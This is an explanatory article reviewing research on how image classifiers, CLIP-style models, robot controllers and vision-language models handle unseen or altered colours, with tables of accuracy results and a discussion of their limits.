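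DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020) tested colour itself in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, a study of agents that learned from people to follow instructions in a simulated playroom. The group removed all 23,000 episodes that contained an orange duck from the training data, but kept other orange objects and ducks in other colours. They then asked the agent to lift an orange duck in a room with other ducks, or to name an orange duck's colour. It did almost as well as an agent trained on all the data.

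This is encouraging, but only one combination of object and colour was missing from a set that was otherwise well covered. The tasks also required the agent to use colour rather than ignore it. An agent could answer the colour question without recognising a duck, and it could sometimes lift the right toy by choosing whatever was orange. In the tests by Wiles and colleagues, naming the colour of a new shape was much easier than naming a shape in a new colour.

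### Sketches of dogs and blue cups

More recently, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. For *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, they trained their own CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photographs, sketches, paintings and other styles. Style takes the place of colour in this test. For example, a model that has seen photographs of cats and dogs, but sketches only of cats, has to recognise a sketch of a dog.

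Kempf and colleagues tested the models on classes they had never seen as sketches. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The "list" is the set of class names the model had to choose from.

| Training pictures besides photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 |
| Sketches of other classes on the list | 19.2 |
| Sketches of classes not on the list | 27.1 |
| Four other styles | 30.1 |
| Four other styles and sketches of other classes on the list | 28.1 |
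| Four other styles and sketches of classes not on the list | 36.9 |
| Sketches of the tested classes as well | 44.3 |

Sketches of other classes on the list slightly reduced accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned a shortcut, namely that a sketch must show one of the classes they had seen as sketches. With sketches of classes that weren't on the list, this shortcut no longer led to a wrong answer, and accuracy improved. (These sketches came from a different collection, which may have contributed to the improvement.)

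The design with plates in every colour allows the same kind of shortcut. An engineer could instead photograph lamps and chairs in every colour, train the classifier on them too, and then remove them from the list of possible answers. The CLIP results suggest that this might work better, and the number of cells would still be close to the sum.

Transfer failed completely for one style, very simple drawings from a game. In one setting, the models recognised 50.7% of these drawings when they had seen the class in that style, but only 1.7% when they had not. Inside the models, these drawings shared fewer units with other styles.

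A network can learn about colour from many more classes during pretraining, but later training can undo this. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) studies a classifier that can already recognise all the classes and is then fine-tuned (trained further) on pictures of only some of them from a new setting. It notes that researchers had seen accuracy on the absent classes drop drastically. Similarly, fine-tuning a pretrained classifier on blue plates alone might make it worse at recognising blue cups.

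*Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) adds a small adapter to a frozen pretrained network to make its features invariant to rotations, shape distortions, noise and crops. It tests those features with a classifier trained only on unaltered pictures. This design would suit a study of colour, but the paper doesn't test colour changes. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) applies pretrained networks to new data sets, but it also distorts the pictures used for fine-tuning, so tolerance on the new classes doesn't have to come from pretraining alone.

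### Differences that could explain the results

The experiments differ greatly in how many classes showed the full variety. Cooper and colleagues showed at least a fifth of their objects from every direction, and Biscione and Bowers varied all ten of their training classes. In Zhou and colleagues' data, one class contained 61% of the pictures. A network can easily learn variation in one class as a peculiarity of that class, so Zhou and colleagues might have got a better result if they had spread the same number of pictures over 20 varied classes.

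Biscione and Bowers compared internal features, because retraining a classifier on the new classes could have made the network lose its invariance. Zhou and colleagues instead measured the final predictions, which also depend on how well the last layer has learned each class. A network could therefore have colour-tolerant features and still misclassify a blue cup.

How easily a model learns to ignore a change also depends on the kind of change. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) found that, with limited augmentation, transformers learned to ignore changes that preserve angles, such as shifts and rotations, more efficiently than changes that don't. Results on rotation or viewpoint are therefore only a rough guide to how a model will handle colour.

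Even clear evidence of transfer wouldn't show that the data requirement grows like the sum. If a network always needs half of the grid, 1,000 classes in 12 colours require 6,000 cells, and the requirement still grows like the product. It grows like the sum only if the number of colours needed per class stays small however many colours there are. Madan and colleagues varied the share of the grid but kept its size fixed within each data set, so their results can't show which is true. When Uselis and colleagues enlarged the grid but kept the number of combinations per value the same, accuracy rose, as expected if the requirement grows like the sum. But they increased the number of values of both attributes together, so it is unclear whether adding classes alone would have the same effect.

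## How far large pretrained models still depend on colour

Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, found that convolutional networks' reliance on colour varied between data sets and that pretraining on ImageNet reduced it. Companies now train models on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, which contain practically every colour, so blue is no longer missing from the training data. Particular combinations of object and colour can still be missing or very rare, because web collections cover these combinations so unevenly.

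Researchers have measured three kinds of mistake involving colour in large pretrained models, sometimes under the same name, "colour bias". A model shown a blue cup might call it a bowl, which is the mistake a classifier trained only on red cups is prone to make. It might recognise the cup but call it green. Or it might get both the object and the colour right but let the colour affect another answer, for instance by rating the blue cup as less well made than an identical red one. A model that makes the second or third kind of mistake may still recognise every cup.

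### New classifiers on frozen features

Uselis and colleagues repeated their grid experiments with pretrained networks, including CLIP and DINOv2 (which learned from pictures without captions or labels). They froze each network, trained a small classifier on its features using only some combinations of two attributes, and tested the classifier on the other combinations. CLIP may have seen all of these during pretraining, so the experiment tests how easily a new classifier can use the features, not what CLIP recognises on its own.

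Overall, the pretrained networks did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but they all still improved when the classifier trained on more combinations. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a classifier with two hidden layers on unseen combinations of abstract shapes with a second attribute. The columns give the share of combinations in the classifier's training data.

| Frozen network | 25% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
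|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet labels) | 55 | 65 | 75 | 82 |
| ResNet-50 (DINO, no labels) | 67 | 80 | 88 | 92 |
| DINOv2 | 70 | 83 | 91 | 95 |
| CLIP | 64 | 74 | 79 | 84 |

A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on these shapes reached about 80% at the highest coverage, so CLIP's pretraining gave it only a small advantage there. (The paper gives the second attribute as colour in one place and as orientation in others, so these figures may not be about colour at all.)

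In another test, which did involve colour, Uselis and colleagues gave the classifier only two combinations for each attribute value, such as a particular shape or colour. In theory, this is enough if the features are additive. They used these combinations to compute one vector for each value, then classified new pictures by comparing their features with the vectors. On every data set, the best network was more than 90% accurate on at least one attribute, but none was right about everything. CLIP was best at predicting colour, such as the hue of a rendered object, and DINOv2 was best at predicting shape, size and orientation. On photographs of real objects, every network predicted colour almost perfectly and shape less well.

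Only accuracy on shape matters for a cup classifier. A classifier built on CLIP's features might reliably detect that a cup is blue and still mistake it for a bowl. DINOv2 looks like the better starting point, although these tests used simple objects rather than kitchenware.

### Photographs with rotated hues

Shifting the hues of photographs, as Lengyel and colleagues did, tests recognition more directly. In September 2026, Kihara and colleagues did this with ImageNet's validation photographs, rotating the hue of each whole picture in steps of 36° to make nine recoloured versions. They tested nine ResNet-34s, all trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs, so the results show how much networks depend on colour without web-scale training data.

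The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the networks. The published averages include the original colours, so we excluded those colours when calculating the middle column.

| Training | Original colours | Rotated hues | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| With random noise | 74.4 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| With stylised copies of the photographs | 72.2 | 61.2 | 62.5 |
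| Adversarial | 66.0 | 48.9 | 49.5 |
| Partly imitating an event-camera network | 69.7 | 64.9 | 64.6 |
| Only imitating an event-camera network | 53.5 | 52.3 | 52.6 |

The ordinary network lost about 13 points when the hues changed and almost as many on greyscale pictures, so most of the loss seems to come from the absence of the usual colours, with wrong colours adding only a little. Singh and colleagues had also found that networks did worse with wrong colours than with none. Part of the loss is unavoidable because some ImageNet classes depend on colour.

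The stylised copies were photographs redrawn in other artistic styles, which destroys their texture and pushes a network towards using shape. Kihara and colleagues tested the network trained on them with pictures in which shape and texture suggested different classes. It used shape 43% of the time, compared with 21% for the ordinary network, but was hardly better at handling new hues. Adversarial training, which uses pictures with tiny changes designed to make the network misclassify them, raised the use of shape to 57% but led to the largest loss, about 17 points. A network that relies more on shape than on texture can therefore still depend heavily on colour.

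Each of the remaining three networks learned partly by imitating another network, trained on ordinary, greyscale or black-and-white pictures. Imitating the greyscale network gave 74.6% accuracy on the original photographs, slightly above the ordinary network's, and raised accuracy on greyscale ones to 69.5%. It also improved tolerance to rotated hues, though by no more than imitating the event-camera network did. A network may therefore gain some tolerance to colour changes without losing accuracy in normal use.

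Training an ordinary network for longer and with stronger augmentation was less effective. When Kihara and colleagues did this, accuracy rose to 75.9% on the original photographs but still fell to 64.0% on the rotated ones.

### Robots that grasp objects in 141 colours

Engineers also use large pretrained models to control robots. In *RoboView-Bias* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), simulated robots had to grasp an object that came in 141 colours. Two of the three control systems, SimpleAgent and MOKA, planned with a general vision-language model, either GPT-4o or Qwen-VL-Max. The third, π0, turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The researchers trained it for this task on demonstrations in which the object's colour did not vary.

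With GPT-4o, MOKA succeeded 72% of the time when the object kept its standard colour and only the camera angle changed slightly, but 24% of the time when the object's colour varied. π0 succeeded 58% and 54% of the time in the same two conditions. All the systems tended to do worse with grey and white objects than with strongly coloured ones, such as red.

Liu and colleagues summarise the effect of colour in a bias coefficient, which is the standard deviation of the success rate across colours divided by its mean. It was 38% for π0 and 139% for MOKA with Qwen-VL-Max. But the robots made only five attempts at each task, so success rates would vary between colours even if colour made no difference. If the attempts are independent and all have the same chance p of success, the expected coefficient is about

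√((1 − p) / 5p)

At π0's average success rate of 54%, chance alone would produce a coefficient of variation of 41%, so its measured 38% is no evidence that colour affected it. At MOKA's average of 23%, chance would produce 82%, but Liu and colleagues measured 139%, so colour clearly affected MOKA.

Part of MOKA's trouble came from colour words. Its planning model called the same block a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block", and a separate detector then had to find the object from that description. The two models also applied colour words differently. In about 18% of cases, the detector's confidence clearly rose when the researchers replaced the planning model's colour word with the name of a similar colour. Adding a step that rewrites ambiguous instructions lowered MOKA's bias coefficient by 54.5%, but it helped the other two systems less.

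A failed grasp is therefore weak evidence that the planning model didn't recognise the block, because the model may have recognised it but described its colour in a way the detector can't use.

### Naming the colour itself

Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested colour naming without objects by showing plain patches of colour to six open models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. On 111 patches that people name consistently, the models gave the expected name 83% to 100% of the time. On a full set of 330 patches, which includes many paler and in-between colours, accuracy fell to between 64% and 83%, as judged by two mathematical models of how people name colours.

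In a larger test with 957 colours, Gomez-Villa and colleagues let the models answer in their own words and collected 100 answers per colour. Some models used few colour names. GLM4.1V called a wide range of shades "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguished "light blue" from "dark blue". Some of these differences are a matter of taste, because a colour on the border between blue and green often has no single right name.

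A model's ability to name colours doesn't show whether it would recognise a blue cup. A classifier that sees only greyscale pictures can't name any colour, but it may recognise cups of every colour. A model that names colours very well might still treat blue as evidence that an object isn't a cup.

### Judgements that change with colour

Colour can also affect models' answers in tasks other than object recognition. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) made images of 100 short sentences, each containing both positive and negative words. They asked four small open models to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, before and after colouring some of the words. On a scale from −1 to +1, colouring the positive words green or blue raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average answer by up to 0.42, and colouring the negative words red lowered it by up to 0.48. LLaVA-Mistral-7B's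 answers hardly changed.

Colour had no effect on Qwen2-VL-7B's answers for longer sentences with all the positive words in one half and all the negative words in the other. The model always answered according to the second half. Ide and colleagues did not match the colours for contrast with the white background, so legibility may explain part of the colour effect.

*Mutual Colormap Dependence* (Vohra, Jiang and Xu, November 2026) tested larger models on medical pictures. A chest radiograph begins as a grid of brightness values, and software uses a table called a colormap to turn each value into a grey or a colour. The study displayed the same pictures in grey and in five colormaps, all of which get lighter as the original value increases. It collected 20,880 answers from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B, 7,680 of them about 64 chest radiographs. Every prompt told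 the model to ignore the colormap.

These models choose their answers partly at random, so an answer can change simply because someone asks again. Vohra and colleagues separate this from the effect of colour with the formula

I = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ)

Here pₖ gives the probabilities of the possible answers under colormap k, p̄ is their average over all K colormaps, and H is entropy, which measures how much the answers vary. If a model answers "yes" half the time under every colormap, the two terms are equal and I is zero. If it always answers "yes" under three colormaps and "no" under the other three, I is 0.69 because the colormap completely determines the answer.

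*ColorBench*, a 2025 benchmark, measures whether vision-language models perform consistently when the colours of a picture change. Vohra and colleagues point out that benchmarks of this kind compare accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change. These benchmarks also don't show whether an answer would have changed even if the colours hadn't.

For the radiographs, Vohra and colleagues asked each question three times under each colormap. All four models' answers depended on the colormap more than chance could explain. The effect was largest for Claude, whose majority answer changed in at least one of the five colour versions on 29 of the 64 radiographs, compared with about 4 expected from asking again in grey. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 16 and about 5. Gemini's majority answer changed on 14 radiographs, which is within the range expected from asking again, so its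 dependence on colour was much weaker.

The next table shows how often the models were right and how often they declined to answer, in per cent. The ranges cover the five colour versions, and declining to answer counts as wrong.

| Model | Right, grey | Right, colour | Declined, grey | Declined, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56 | 49–58 | 0 | 0–3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 | 54–59 | 3 | 4–6 |
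| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 64–68 | 5 | 3–5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 54 | 32–41 | 8 | 27–38 |

Only Qwen became much less accurate, mostly because it declined to answer more often. But the models weren't good at this task to begin with. Half of the radiographs were positive cases, so always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. A model that is close to guessing can easily change its answers, and the same model might be more consistent when identifying a cup.

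The experiment also included 50 easier questions about other medical pictures, such as whether a picture contains the liver. These questions are closer to recognising a cup. The models answered 78% to 90% of them correctly in grey. In colour, GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to between 76% and 84%, depending on the colormap, and Qwen fell from 78% to between 60% and 74%. Claude and Gemini stayed within 6 points of their grey results. Each model answered each question only once per colormap, so a single question changes a score by 2 points and the smaller differences could be chance. However, Claude's and GPT-5.4's answers disagreed more when the colormap changed than when the question was repeated in grey.

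Telling the models to ignore colour did not prevent any of this. When Vohra and colleagues added a second reminder to the prompt, disagreement changed detectably in only two of eight comparisons. It fell for Claude and rose for GPT-5.4.

Hue may not be the only cause, since a new colormap also changes the contrast between neighbouring parts of the picture. Vohra and colleagues suggest testing harmless changes such as shifting the picture by one pixel, which would show whether the models are sensitive to colour in particular or to any change. Their results for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models may also be out of date, because all three companies have since released newer ones.
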